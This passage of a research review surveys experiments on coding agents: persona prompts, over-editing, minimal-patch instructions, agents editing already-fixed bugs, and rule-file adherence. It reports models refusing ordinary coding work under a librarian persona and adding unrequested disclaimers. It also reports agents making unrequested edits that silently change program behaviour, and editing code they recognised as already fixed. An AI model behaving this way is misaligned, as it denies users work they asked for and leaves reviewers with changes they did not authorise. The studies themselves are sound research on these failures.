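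| Model | System prompt | Mean length of reply (characters) | Change in length | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Neutral | 3,472 | | 0.92 |
| | Maya, thorough engineer | 4,026 | +16% | 0.87 |
| | Ron, minimalist engineer | 2,427 | −30% | 0.90 |
| | Linnea, librarian | 2,794 | −20% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | Neutral | 1,569 | | 0.97 |
| | Maya, thorough engineer | 1,516 | −3% | 0.96 |
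| | Ron, minimalist engineer | 1,180 | −25% | 0.96 |
| | Linnea, librarian | 1,429 | −9% | 0.95 |

On Opus, both engineer personas changed reply length in the direction their biographies suggest, and neither improved correctness. On GPT-5.5, the Maya persona made almost no difference, while Ron shortened replies by 25%, compared with 30% on Opus. Relative to the normal spread in length, though, Ron's effect on GPT-5.5 was a little over half its size on Opus (0.67 standard deviations against 1.15).

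Ron's biography also made Opus more consistent. Salomon and colleagues compared the structure of the code across the five attempts at each task and found them much more alike with Ron's biography than with the neutral prompt. Maya's biography had no such effect. A team might value predictably structured code, but the experiment didn't test whether people found it easier to read.

Shorter replies do not necessarily mean smaller changes. The character counts include any explanation around the code, and Ron's biography mentions that his review comments are short, so some of the missing 30% may be explanation that a reviewer would have wanted. The models also wrote single replies rather than working as agents in a repository, so there was no diff to measure and no unrelated code to leave alone.

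The biography of Linnea, the librarian, had the largest effect. With it, 55 of Opus's 60 replies included a disclaimer, such as a remark that the writer was not a software developer. Twelve replies contained no code. One began, "I think you've got the wrong Linnea, or at least the wrong desk." GPT-5.5 produced no disclaimers or refusals in its 59 usable replies.

All 12 refusals were on tasks that asked for new code, including every reply to two of the TypeScript tasks. When there was existing code to refactor or debug, Opus always replied with code. Replies without code scored zero, and the other 48 replies averaged about 0.84, so the refusals account for most, though perhaps not all, of the fall in correctness.

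The librarian result matters, even though nobody would give a coding agent that role on purpose, because Linnea's biography doesn't mention declining to program. The model must have inferred that behaviour from the character. Senior engineers delegate, push back on requests and postpone work, and an agent that follows that role closely could copy these habits along with the useful ones. Salomon and colleagues didn't observe any of this with Maya or Ron.

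### How far the experiment can be trusted

With neutral prompts, the two models already passed 92% and 97% of the tests, so a persona had little room to raise the score. Salomon and colleagues say they can't rule out a benefit on harder tasks. They also couldn't establish that the engineer personas were harmless, because the small drops in Opus's pass rate, to 87% and 90%, could be noise or a real effect.

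Ron's biography contains the sentence "The code you write is usually shorter than your teammates." Both models may have treated this as an instruction to be brief, in which case the rest of the biography had no effect. The researchers could have checked this by testing the biography without the sentence and the sentence without the biography, but they left that for future work.

The researchers counted disclaimers and refusals only after noticing them in the replies, so that part of the study was not preregistered. The evidence that personas affect correctness differently on the two models is also weaker than it first appears, because five replies to one task tend to resemble each other. The 480 replies to 12 tasks therefore provide less evidence than replies to 480 separate tasks would. When the researchers accounted for this, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.12).

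The difference in length held up more clearly, though how clearly depended on the measure. It was strong for visible characters, a measure the researchers promoted after seeing the data. For tokens, the units of text a model processes and the measure they had preregistered, it only just met their threshold. The token result no longer met the threshold when they excluded one task whose prompt had accidentally leaked notes about its hidden tests.

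Both models also have successors now, which may differ in their sensitivity to roles. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were flagship models of the same period, yet the librarian persona affected them in completely different ways, so a team would have to test a persona again whenever it changed models.

### Describing the user instead of the model

*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, September 2026) tested prompts that described the developer the model was helping and gave the model itself no persona. The 18 descriptions combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders, and either one or seven years of experience. Two models each attempted 1,055 competitive programming problems with every description and with a plain prompt.

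None of this information is relevant to the problems, but accuracy still changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6% of the problems with the plain prompt and 66.0% on average with a description. All 18 descriptions gave lower scores, but only the drop of 3.6 percentage points for a junior, non-binary Indian developer was statistically significant after correction. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored higher with the descriptions. It solved 36.7% with the plain prompt and between 40% and 42% with each description, and every gain was significant.

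Irrelevant personas raised accuracy on GPT-OSS-120B and lowered it on another model, but the gain on GPT-OSS-120B probably reflects fewer unfinished replies rather than better programming. Gupta and colleagues had to exclude 3,928 of its replies, about a fifth of the total, because they ran out of space before reaching an answer. The plain prompt lost 275 replies, while the other prompts lost about 203 each. The reported accuracies work out as fractions of all 1,055 problems, so a missing reply counts as a failure. Among finished replies, accuracy was about 50% with the plain prompt and 51% with a description.

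The descriptions may have led the model to reason more briefly and so finish more often, which would be useful but wouldn't be an improvement in programming skill. The researchers' retries, which recovered nearly 3,000 other replies, may also by chance have recovered more of the replies with descriptions.

The changes in manner were much more obvious. About two thirds of Gemini's replies contained a greeting suited to the user's supposed culture, such as "Olá" or "Namaste", and a third contained text in another language. The researchers had chosen the prompt wording that brought out these markers most strongly, so everyday use would probably produce fewer.

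Seniority affected Gemini's code as well. Gupta and colleagues scored the code with a maintainability index, a rough proxy for how easily a person could maintain it, based on its length, complexity and number of distinct elements. The plain prompt averaged 75.6. With descriptions of senior users, the averages ranged from 71 to 74, and with descriptions of junior users, from 65 to 71. No description made a significant difference to the scores for GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers warn that comments in other languages may have distorted the index. If the pattern is real, developers who mention being beginners get more complicated code from Gemini, when they presumably need simpler code.

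### Profiles of real experts

A job title contains very little information, so a fairer test might describe an expert's thinking in detail. *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) did this with a tool that collects a person's public work and turns it into a file for an agent to read. It covered four well-known AI researchers and engineers: Andrej Karpathy, Richard Sutton, Kaiming He and Jeff Dean. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5, was given either no file, a persona of about 33 words ("You are Andrej Karpathy" and a short description), a long profile that another model wrote from memory, or the tool's long profile built from the person's public work.

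One set of tasks required engineering judgment. In one task, the agent reviewed a training script of about 120 lines into which Kassis had planted eight faults. In another, it had to explain why training ran 40% slower after a move to new machines. A separate set of questions covered obscure statements the four experts had made, each taken from a single record.

| What the agent read | Planted problems found | Obscure questions answered, out of 20 | Wrong positions attributed to the expert, out of 20 |
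|---|---|---|---|
| No file | 95–97% | 8 | 0 |
| Short persona | 94–96% | 5 | 1–3 |
| Profile from memory | 96–97% | 9 | 3–4 |
| Profile from sources | 95–96% | 20 | 0 |

The ranges cover the different AI graders, and the number of questions answered comes from the main grader. The sourced profile's perfect score is expected because Kassis wrote the questions from the same material as the profiles. A plain keyword search over that material answered 15 to 17 questions. Having the information helped, but presenting it as a portrait of an expert made no clear difference.

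No profile appeared to improve the agent's judgment on the planted problems, but an agent with no profile already found nearly all of them, which left little room for improvement. Kassis then wrote 16 new scenarios that called for an expert's principles without naming the expert, and every version of the agent scored at least 94%. These tests show that the profiles did little harm, but not whether a profile of Jeff Dean would help an agent with a problem it would otherwise get wrong.

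The errors on obscure questions are more informative. The agent tended to decline when it had no file and didn't know an answer, but with the short persona it sometimes gave a plausible answer that the record didn't support. When asked what He considers the most important discovery of deep learning, it named residual connections, the technique He is best known for. The documented answer was that what a network learns on one task transfers to others. The numbers are small, but all four graders found such errors with both profiles written without sources, and none of them found any with the sourced profile or with no file.

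If this carries over to software projects, an agent told that it is a senior engineer on the billing team might confidently state the team's date conventions instead of looking them up. Nobody has tested this, but Yang's argument gives reason to expect it, since the role suggests knowledge that the prompt doesn't supply.

Kassis also tested how recognisable the personas were by having four AI judges guess which of the four experts the agent was imitating. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. On short open questions, such as how to choose a research agenda, the judges identified the short persona in 67–83% of answers. Adding about 7,000 characters of background material to the same questions lowered the rate by about 20 points. On the engineering tasks with planted problems, the rate was only 25–29%. A coding agent reads far more than 7,000 characters in an ordinary repository,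 so a role stated in one line may have little influence by the time the agent edits a file. But the test measured only how recognisable the expert was, and a habit such as writing short functions could persist even when judges can no longer identify the expert.

### Skill and habits

The models scored near the maximum on these coding tests, so a role could still add skill on harder tasks, but evidence from other fields makes this less likely. In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) gave models difficult academic questions and found that roles such as "a world-class physics expert" did not reliably improve accuracy. Telling the model that it was a layperson or a small child often reduced accuracy. Answering these questions has little in common with working in a repository, but the models had room to improve on them.

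Earlier results are more mixed. Kassis cites a study of 162 personas on four families of models, in which most effects were indistinguishable from noise. In another study Kassis cites, of nine models and 27 tasks, expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference. A third found that role-play prompts improved reasoning by getting models to work step by step. Recent models often do that unprompted, and thinking can't be turned off on several of Anthropic's current models. This may be why a benefit that was real in 2024 is hard to find now.

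Roles seem able to reduce performance much more than they improve it. This makes sense if a role affects which abilities the model uses but doesn't change the abilities themselves. Opus could write the code that it declined to write as a librarian. By the same reasoning, "You are a senior engineer" would help only if it led the model to use abilities it otherwise wouldn't, and a current model in a coding harness already behaves like a competent programmer.

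Salomon and colleagues describe a persona as a behavioural policy, a set of habits and priorities that the prompt activates. Whether those habits help depends on the goal. Ron's suited tests that reward short, working code. Maya's extra structure did not raise her scores on those tests but might help in a program that a team has to maintain for ten years. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found the same trade-off outside programming. It compared prompts on 1,140 open-ended questions. Expert roles did best on requests for advice, while prompts without a role did better on conceptual and explanatory questions about technology. A pull request description is mostly explanation, so an expert persona could plausibly make it harder to follow.

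Someone who knows which habits they want can name them without inventing a character. Ron's single sentence about short code may account for the entire effect of Ron's biography. Direct limits on what an agent may edit are also easier to test than a personality.

Yang's argument remains untested, because none of these personas included facts about a particular project and no task rewarded necessary work that the request didn't mention. An experiment could test it by giving agents the calculator request with and without the title "senior engineer", and with and without a note that the public will use the program. If Yang is right, the note should make agents write tests, and the title alone should make little difference.

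## Experiments on telling an agent to change only what is needed

A developer who wants only the date parser fixed can tell the agent to leave the rest of the code unchanged, without asking it to act like a senior engineer. Researchers have tested limits like this on single functions and, less directly, on whole repositories. They usually count changed lines or tokens, which measures the size of the diff but not whether the omitted changes would have been useful.

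### Functions with a known fix

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 short, working Python functions and planted one or two small bugs in each, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". Half of the functions could be fixed by changing one token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and none needed more than two lines changed. Because the researchers had planted the bugs, they knew how small a correct fix could be, which is rarely clear for an ordinary bug.

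They measured over-editing by excess edit distance. The distance d between two versions of a function is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. The excess is then

d(model's version, buggy version) − d(known fix, buggy version).

Suppose a buggy function has 100 tokens, which is about the median in this experiment, and the known fix replaces one of them. The distance between the buggy function and the fix is 1/100, or 0.01. A model makes the same replacement but also adds 25 tokens of input checks. Its version has 125 tokens and differs from the buggy one by 26 edits, so its distance is 26/125, or 0.208, which exceeds the known fix's distance by about 0.20. With 15 extra tokens, the excess would be about 0.13. An excess of zero means the model changed no more than the known fix did.

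Zhu and colleagues gave each model two versions of the same prompt. Both called the model a Python expert, told it not to change the function's signature, and asked it to fix the function. The second version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". With this addition, the average excess across 50 model settings fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in every setting. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points, from 81.5% to 83.7%, or about nine more functions out of 400. It rose in 40 of the 50 settings. The Python expert role was in both versions, so it can't explain the difference.

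The size of the effect depended on the model. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning fell only from 0.070 to 0.056, since it made small edits even without the instruction. Neither more reasoning nor a larger model reliably reduced over-editing.

One function needed a one-line correction, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. The new lines checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. The one-line correction and GPT-5.4's version passed the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 classify the 530 most heavily over-edited repairs from five models. Almost two thirds added broad checks or fallbacks, and a similar share reworked the calculation instead of correcting it. About a third changed the function's outputs or side effects in ways the tests didn't catch, so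 reviewers can't assume the extra code is harmless.

The researchers tried other wordings on Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model.

| Added instruction | Excess edit distance | Repairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 79.0% |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 0.074 | 80.3% |
| Find the bug, then fix it | 0.050 | 81.3% |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 80.8% |
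| Change at most three lines | 0.024 | 79.3% |

The strictest limits shrank the repairs most, and in experiments on rule files, prohibitions also helped more than directives. But the three-line budget was safe only because no correct fix needed more than two lines. It would rule out the four-line date-parser fix.

To test whether the measure reflects how easy a repair is to review, Zhu and colleagues showed 100 pairs of working repairs to three developers with five to ten years of experience. Each pair fixed the same function, and the developers didn't know which models had written the repairs. In 94.8% of pairs, excluding ties, the majority found the repair with the lower excess easier to review. This result rests on the opinions of three acquaintances of the researchers, and nobody timed them or counted the bugs they missed. In di Biase and colleagues' experiment, reviewers also preferred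 separated changes but didn't find more bugs in them.

A single annotator then looked at 100 working repairs with a high excess. In 79 of them, some edits were unnecessary. Another 17 were reasonable fixes that differed from the known one, and four were unclear. The measure therefore exaggerates over-editing slightly.

The larger problem is that these tasks suit the instruction very well. Each buggy function was one or two small edits away from correct code, so "keep as much of the original code as possible" also gave the model an accurate hint that nearly all the code was right. This hint may explain part of the higher pass rate. A developer usually can't promise the same about a real bug, which may come from a design that needs replacing.

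### Repair systems on whole repositories

Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, found little sign that such instructions work on larger tasks. They collected patches from 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects on GitHub. They compared each successful patch with the project developers' fix for the same issue. The median system's patches changed 122% more lines than the developers' fixes.

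They then sorted the systems by what their prompts asked for.

| Instruction to keep the patch small | Average number of changed lines, compared with the developer's fix |
|---|---|
| Explicit | +209% |
| Implicit | +50% |
| None | +191% |

Systems explicitly told to change only what was needed produced patches about as large as systems given no such instruction. Luo and colleagues concluded that how a system produces a repair matters far more than the wording of its prompt.

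The comparison can't show what would happen if a user added the instruction to a particular agent. The experiment with short functions changed only one clause and kept the model and task the same. The 28 systems differ in their models, their tools, how much code they read and how often they revise a patch, and any of these differences could hide the effect of an instruction. A developer may also have added the instruction because the system's patches were too large, so the instruction could be working even if the patches are still larger than average. The figure for implicit instructions suggests that the groups differ in other ways too, because a hint is unlikely to work better than a direct request. Luo and colleagues describe these results as associations rather than causes.

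Repeated revision was more clearly associated with larger patches. Systems that revised their patches changed 406% more lines than developers on average, compared with 96% more for systems that didn't. *Adversarial Review* (2026) gives an example of how this can happen. The task was to add one option to a class that writes tables, and a model working alone solved it with a 24-line patch. In a second setup, one agent reviewed the work and another criticised the review. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the class's read function separately. The critic didn't object that this was out of scope, so the main agent added a read function and removed an existing setting. The resulting 32-line patch failed the tests. This is only one case, but it resembles Anthropic's experience with reviewer agents that asked for protection against hypothetical problems.

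The size of the task may explain much of the disagreement between Zhu and colleagues and Luo and colleagues. A model that repairs a ten-line function has all the relevant code in its prompt and can over-edit only by rewriting the function. An agent in a repository has to find the right place to edit and decide how many other places need to change. It may also leave new tests or bug-reproduction scripts in the patch. Each of the four systems with the largest patches left tests or scripts in at least 136 of its successful patches. An agent can add new files like these and still obey an instruction to keep the original code.

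An agent in a large repository may also need to know where the task ends, which the instruction "keep it minimal" doesn't specify. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports a 40-task pilot in which researchers gave an agent explicit information about the roles of different parts of the project.

| Outcome over 40 tasks | Without the information | With the information |
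|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary edits | 56 | 22 |
| Expected edits that the agent missed | 62 | 34 |
| Tasks that satisfied the required tests | 11 | 26 |
| Patches acceptable under a strict standard | 9 | 18 |

The agent made fewer unnecessary edits and missed fewer necessary ones. Developers would want both results from a scope instruction. But the information may have revealed part of the solution, and someone has to have it before the work starts. In the date-parser example, the developer would have to know about the copied helper to say whether the agent should fix it.

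### Testing which edits are necessary

Both measures treat extra lines as a fault, but some of those lines may be useful. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, tested this by removing the edits one at a time. They analysed 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with 18 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Most runs were on SWE-bench Verified, and 932 were on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five programming languages.

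The researchers divided each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines. They removed each block in turn, reran the task's tests, and restored the block before removing the next. A block counted as needed if the tests failed without it. Necessity precision is the fraction of blocks that were needed.

In their example, also a date parser, an issue reports that the parser raises an error on an empty string when it should return nothing. An agent submits a patch with four blocks. One fixes the bug, and the other three check the input's type, write a debugging message and rename a variable. The tests fail only when the researchers remove the fix, so the necessity precision is 1/4. A patch with the fix alone would score 1.

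On SWE-bench Verified, agents changed 2.33 times as many lines as developers did, which is close to the ratio in Luo and colleagues' comparison. However, 61% of the extra edits were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation, and the rest were comments and formatting. Outside test files, agents changed only 1.09 times as many lines as developers did.

The ratio of 2.33 is also a little unfair to agents. Every SWE-bench task comes from a pull request in which the developer changed at least one test file, but the benchmark stores those tests separately from the fix. Goel and colleagues compared the agent's whole patch with the developer's fix alone. An agent that wrote the same fix and tests as the developer would therefore appear to have written too much.

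For code alone, average necessity precision was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, and three, all from Google's Gemini Flash series, left significantly more. On DeepSWE, where the tasks are mostly new features, agents and developers were about equal (0.797 and 0.785). Code made up 58% of the extra edits there, and the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. Agents' advantage on bug fixes may therefore not hold for new features.

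Necessity precision also misses some over-editing. A successful patch with only one block of changed code scores 1 by definition, however long the block is. Half of the developers' patches and 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's had only one block. If a model replaces one line with 60 adjacent lines, the change counts as one needed block, while excess edit distance would show the problem. Agents could therefore make few separate unnecessary changes and still write fixes that are longer than needed. When Goel and colleagues compared only patches with several blocks, agents still did about as well as developers, but this doesn't show how much of each block was necessary.

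### A stricter check

The benchmark's tests don't cover everything a fix should do. When Goel and colleagues relied on them alone, a third of the developers' own code blocks appeared unnecessary. So they had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that called the changed code and printed the results. They ran each script on the full patch, the patch without the block in question, and the developer's version. If the developer's version behaved like the full patch, they counted the block as needed even though no test required it.

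| A block of code counts as needed if | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| The task's tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| The tests fail without it, or it makes the same change in behaviour as the developer's version | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| The tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour at all | 0.978 | 0.970 |

Both scores rise under the stricter check, but the developers' score rises more, so agents go from 2.3 points ahead to 4.5 points behind. This check favours developers because it compares their code with itself, so a developer's block always matches, even if it changes what the program does. In the last row, any change in behaviour is accepted, which removes this advantage and puts agents slightly ahead again.

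The stricter check seems more useful for judging scope, because the developer's version is some evidence of the intended behaviour. Of the agents' blocks that the tests didn't need and the researchers could check, 45% changed behaviour that the developer's version had left alone, for example by raising or suppressing an error on a nearby input. Only 11% made no difference that the scripts could detect. A reviewer therefore has to read most of the unneeded code carefully, even though there isn't much of it.

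Goel and colleagues planned to have people label which blocks they would remove, but had not done so. In a study they cite, maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, so a needed block may still be unacceptable.

In these runs, agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix and another 11% while revising it. Debugging leftovers, such as forgotten print statements, made up only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks, so telling agents to clean up after debugging would remove very little.

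The researchers wrote two instructions to test on working agents, one to undo any edit made to test an idea that turned out to be wrong, and the other to justify every block before submitting. They also registered a prediction about instructions to preserve existing code, like the one that worked on short functions. They didn't run any of these experiments, because they designed them around debugging leftovers and found so few. We still don't know from these studies whether one sentence about keeping the original code reduces over-editing by a current agent in a real repository. Anthropic says its own scope instruction for Fable 5.1 does something similar, but it published no figures.

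### Trimming a finished patch

A user could also let the agent finish and then ask for a smaller patch. Luo and colleagues tried this with four repair systems. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the issue, the relevant code and the finished patch, and asked it to write a more concise version. They compared the results with those of RECAP, a tool they built by training a smaller model to shorten patches. The percentages in the table show how many more lines the patches changed than the developers' fixes did.

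| Repair system | Original patches | After prompting Sonnet 4.5 | After RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 solved, +18% | 215 solved, +1% | 258 solved, −10% |
| Moatless | 354 solved, +133% | 310 solved, +22% | 350 solved, +5% |
| SWE-agent | 333 solved, +691% | 303 solved, +42% | 357 solved, +25% |
| OpenHands | 359 solved, +127% | 330 solved, +8% | 363 solved, −3% |

Prompting made the patches much smaller, but each system solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks, or 8% to 15% of the total. A developer who saw only the diffs would probably prefer the shorter versions and might not notice that one in ten no longer worked.

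RECAP made most of the patches even smaller and kept the number of solved tasks about the same or raised it. It broke some working patches, 27 for Agentless, but repaired 31 that had failed. The tool is given the issue, so it may correct a wrong fix while shortening it.

Luo and colleagues also report a safer mode that keeps the shorter patch only if it passes the tests and otherwise returns the original. This mode solved 23 to 42 more tasks than the original systems. But the tests came from the benchmark and check the behaviour that the issue asks for. A developer with a new bug usually doesn't have such tests yet, so these gains overstate what to expect in everyday work.

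Self-review did less damage in the study by Goel and colleagues. They showed models their own successful patches and asked them to justify every block of code and drop any they couldn't justify. For a few older models, a related model did the review instead. By the stricter check, 66% of the dropped blocks were unneeded, but the models found only 36% of all the unneeded blocks. The deletions broke 1.8% of the patches.

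Several differences could explain why this did so much less harm than the rewriting by Sonnet 4.5. The models could only delete blocks, not rewrite them, and most were newer. They also left about three quarters of the patches unchanged. Asking the agent to justify each block looks like a fairly safe final step, but it shouldn't be relied on to find every unnecessary change.

Goel and colleagues also tried removing every block of code that the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests could pass without. This found 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and only 89% of the patches still solved the task. The method also worked only for the 2,495 patches with suitable tests. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed made almost no difference to the amount of unneeded code, because the agent had already written most of it by then.

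### Training models to make smaller edits

If over-editing is mostly a habit, model developers could train it away so that users wouldn't need the instruction. Zhu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a very small model. They first trained it to imitate minimal fixes for a fixed set of bug types. It then repaired 93% of new bugs of the same types but only 46% of bugs of other types, and it became worse at programming in general. It seems to have memorised how to reverse particular bugs.

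Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many repairs and receives a score for each, worked better. A failed repair scored −0.2, and a working one scored 0.1 minus its excess edit distance, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored less than a failure. On unfamiliar types of bugs, the trained model repaired 78% with an average excess of 0.05, and its general programming ability didn't suffer. A model rewarded for correctness alone repaired 74% with an excess of 0.19.

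The trained model also made smaller edits to real Java bugs, changing 35 tokens on average instead of 52. It solved only 7% of those bugs, about the same as before training, so this is weak evidence about stronger models.

*QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) trains models on a similar principle but penalizes extra edits only when the repairs are correct often enough. This should keep a model from learning to make tiny changes that don't work. The method reduced unnecessary edits and improved correctness on the kind of code it was designed for. When Luo and colleagues applied it to whole repositories, it solved 49 to 102 fewer tasks than the four systems they compared it with. But it had to write its own fixes from scratch and used a smaller model than most of those systems, so the lower score doesn't show that the training did harm.

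RECAP's training shows the same danger of teaching a model to be brief. After learning from pairs of long and short patches, its model solved an average of 276 tasks across the four systems, down from 293 before any training. A second stage, which taught it to prefer developers' concise patches to some of its own attempts, raised the average to 332. Goel and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, removing unneeded blocks from the example runs that companies use for training, since models seem to write the excess as part of the fix.

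### When no change is needed

Sometimes no code change is needed. A user may report the leap-year bug after a colleague has already fixed it, or two people may report it separately. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, which tests whether agents leave the code alone in such cases. The researchers took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the developer's fix and gave the agent the original bug report. The agent could add tests or documentation, but any change to the program's code counted as a failure.

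The five models they tested changed code unnecessarily in 35% to 65% of cases, even though the agents had a working environment and could see the fix as the latest entry in the project's history. The researchers then tried different instructions on two of the models.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
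| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling agents to reproduce the bug first, as a good engineer might, didn't help Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. The instruction assumed there was a bug to fix. Both models did much better when given explicit permission to make no changes. On ordinary tasks with a real bug, this wording made no clear difference to Sonnet's resolve rate, and GPT-5.4 mini did no worse than with the bug report alone.

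Records of Sonnet's runs help explain the difference. In about 80% of runs with either reproduction instruction, Sonnet recognised that the bug was already fixed, but without permission to stop, it often edited the code anyway. More thinking barely helped GPT-5.4 mini, which went from 61.5% at low effort to 65.8% at the highest. The problem seems to lie more in what the agents treat as success than in their ability to work out the facts.

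In a blog post on an earlier version of the experiment, the ETH SRI Lab suggests that training causes this, because it rewards models for producing patches and hardly ever for concluding that none is needed. That is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. The earlier version used a different set of 235 tasks, including some from less well-known projects, and GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in only 24% of them. Permission to stop raised this to 77%, while the instruction to reproduce the bug, on its own, raised it to 30%. The base rate depends on the tasks, but permission to stop helped a great deal in both sets.

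This permission can also make an agent too passive. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared 150 tasks in which a weaker model had already attempted a fix and got it wrong. Given only the bug report, Sonnet wrongly left the code unchanged in 71% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. With permission to stop, the rates rose to 81% and 94%, so the permission made an existing problem worse. Both agents seem to have trusted the earlier attempt too easily.

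Suppose someone has already corrected the date parser for 29 February 2024 but forgotten that 2100 isn't a leap year. An agent that checks only the date in the bug report will find nothing wrong and stop. The developer could reduce this risk by asking the agent to test several related dates, though FixedBench didn't include an instruction like that.

### Small diffs and the duty to add tests

Engineers are supposed to keep changes small, but also to add a test when they fix a bug. If the test for 29 February takes six lines, it more than doubles the date-parser diff. By the line count that Luo and colleagues used, the test makes the change worse. FixedBench ignores added tests, and Goel and colleagues count them separately from code. An agent that follows "make the smallest possible patch" literally would leave the test out. The short-function experiment can't show how often this happens,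 because its models only had to repair a function.

The tests that agents add seem useful. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had changed. The agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the projects' existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's own tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. Because added tests make diffs larger, judging agents only by diff size would discourage some of their better work.

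But a reviewer has to read tests too, and some of them cover unneeded code. In patches that contained both tests and unneeded code, 38% of the test blocks referred to names that appeared only in the unneeded code. Over-editing can therefore add both an extra feature and its tests to a diff. Agents also rarely showed that their tests detected the original bug. They ran a test that failed before the fix and passed afterwards in only 9% of the patches with tests. In about half of the patches with tests, they wrote all the tests after finishing the necessary code, when it is easy to write a test that only confirms what the code does.

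Models differ greatly in how many tests they add without being asked. GPT-6 Astra edited tests in all 400 of its patches that Goel and colleagues analysed, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 45 of 367. A request for small diffs might usefully restrain Astra, but could stop Sonnet 5.5 from writing the few tests it does. This may be one reason OpenAI tells GPT-6.2 to skip new tests unless there is a specific need for them, though OpenAI doesn't give that reason.

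Tests may also give an agent something useful to do when the code needs no changes. In FixedBench, Sonnet added a test in 69% of the runs in which it correctly left the code alone and in 41% of the runs in which it didn't. Gloaguen and colleagues think the agent's tendency to act went into checking the fix. The agent may also have learned from writing the test that the bug was gone.

A developer can avoid most of the conflict by applying the limit only to existing code and asking for the test separately. For the date parser, the developer could tell the agent to change only what the leap-year fix requires and to add one test that fails without the fix. A reviewer can check the test by removing the fix and running the test again, which is faster than deciding whether a diff is as small as it could be.

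## Experiments on rule files and prescribed working methods

The limits in those experiments applied to one task at a time. Teams usually want a limit to hold for every task, so they write it in a rule file or describe a working method in a skill file. Such an instruction can fail because the agent ignores it, or because the agent follows it and the code is no better.

### How often agents follow rules

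Huang and colleagues used *Harness-IF* to measure how well coding agents follow rules. They gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each lasting several turns, and ran every task three times. Each task came with 25 to 35 rules. The researchers scored each rule separately, leaving out rules that the agent had no occasion to follow or break. In all, they scored 256 different rules.

The models followed 72% to 86% of the rules that applied, and Claude Opus 4.7 did best. At 86%, an agent with 20 applicable rules would break about three per task.

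These figures also overstate the effect of the rules, because an agent gets credit for following a rule even if it would have done the same thing without it. For example, if AGENTS.md forbids refactoring unrelated code, an agent that would have left that code alone anyway still counts as a success. To find out what agents do by default, Huang and colleagues reran tasks on nine models with the rule withheld. When at least five of the nine models behaved the same way, they labelled the rule by that result. They had this evidence for 287 of the 642 rules in their library, and many of the other labels came from earlier annotations.

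The models scored between 66% and 79% on rules that go against the usual default. Every model did worse on these rules than overall, by 5.8 percentage points on average. These rules make up about half of the verdicts in the overall score, so the gap between them and the other rules is about twice as large, roughly 12 points.

Agents were worst at following rules about the form of their output (71%) and best at following numerical limits (83%). They followed firm requirements and prohibitions 76% of the time and preferences 91% of the time, probably because preferences often match what a model does anyway. More than three quarters of the failures were omissions, in which the agent didn't do something a rule required. This is mainly because most of the rules required something. Agents broke rules that demanded an action or a minimum only slightly more often (24%) than rules that forbade an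 action or set a maximum (21%).

The exact percentages are uncertain because another model, GPT-5.2, had a part in 87% of the verdicts. When a different model judged 116 of the same cases, the two agreed 62% of the time, which is only a little better than chance. The gap between default and non-default behaviour is more reliable. It was 13 points instead of 5.8 in the smaller set of cases that a program could check, though that set had a different mix of rules.

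### Long files and long sessions

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested a rule that no agent would follow by default. The rule, placed in a CLAUDE.md file, required Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly for an internal audit system. In sessions without the rule, none of the 1,669 functions had the comment.

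McMillan ran 1,650 sessions on two TypeScript projects, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rule file ranged from 25 to 500 lines, and the rule appeared at the top, at the bottom or at one of three places in between. Some sessions had several rule files, and in some of those AGENTS.md contradicted the rule by forbidding the comments it required when they were inside functions. None of these differences had a detectable effect on whether the agent followed the rule. The statistical analysis favoured no effect for length and contradiction, and was inconclusive for position and the number of files.

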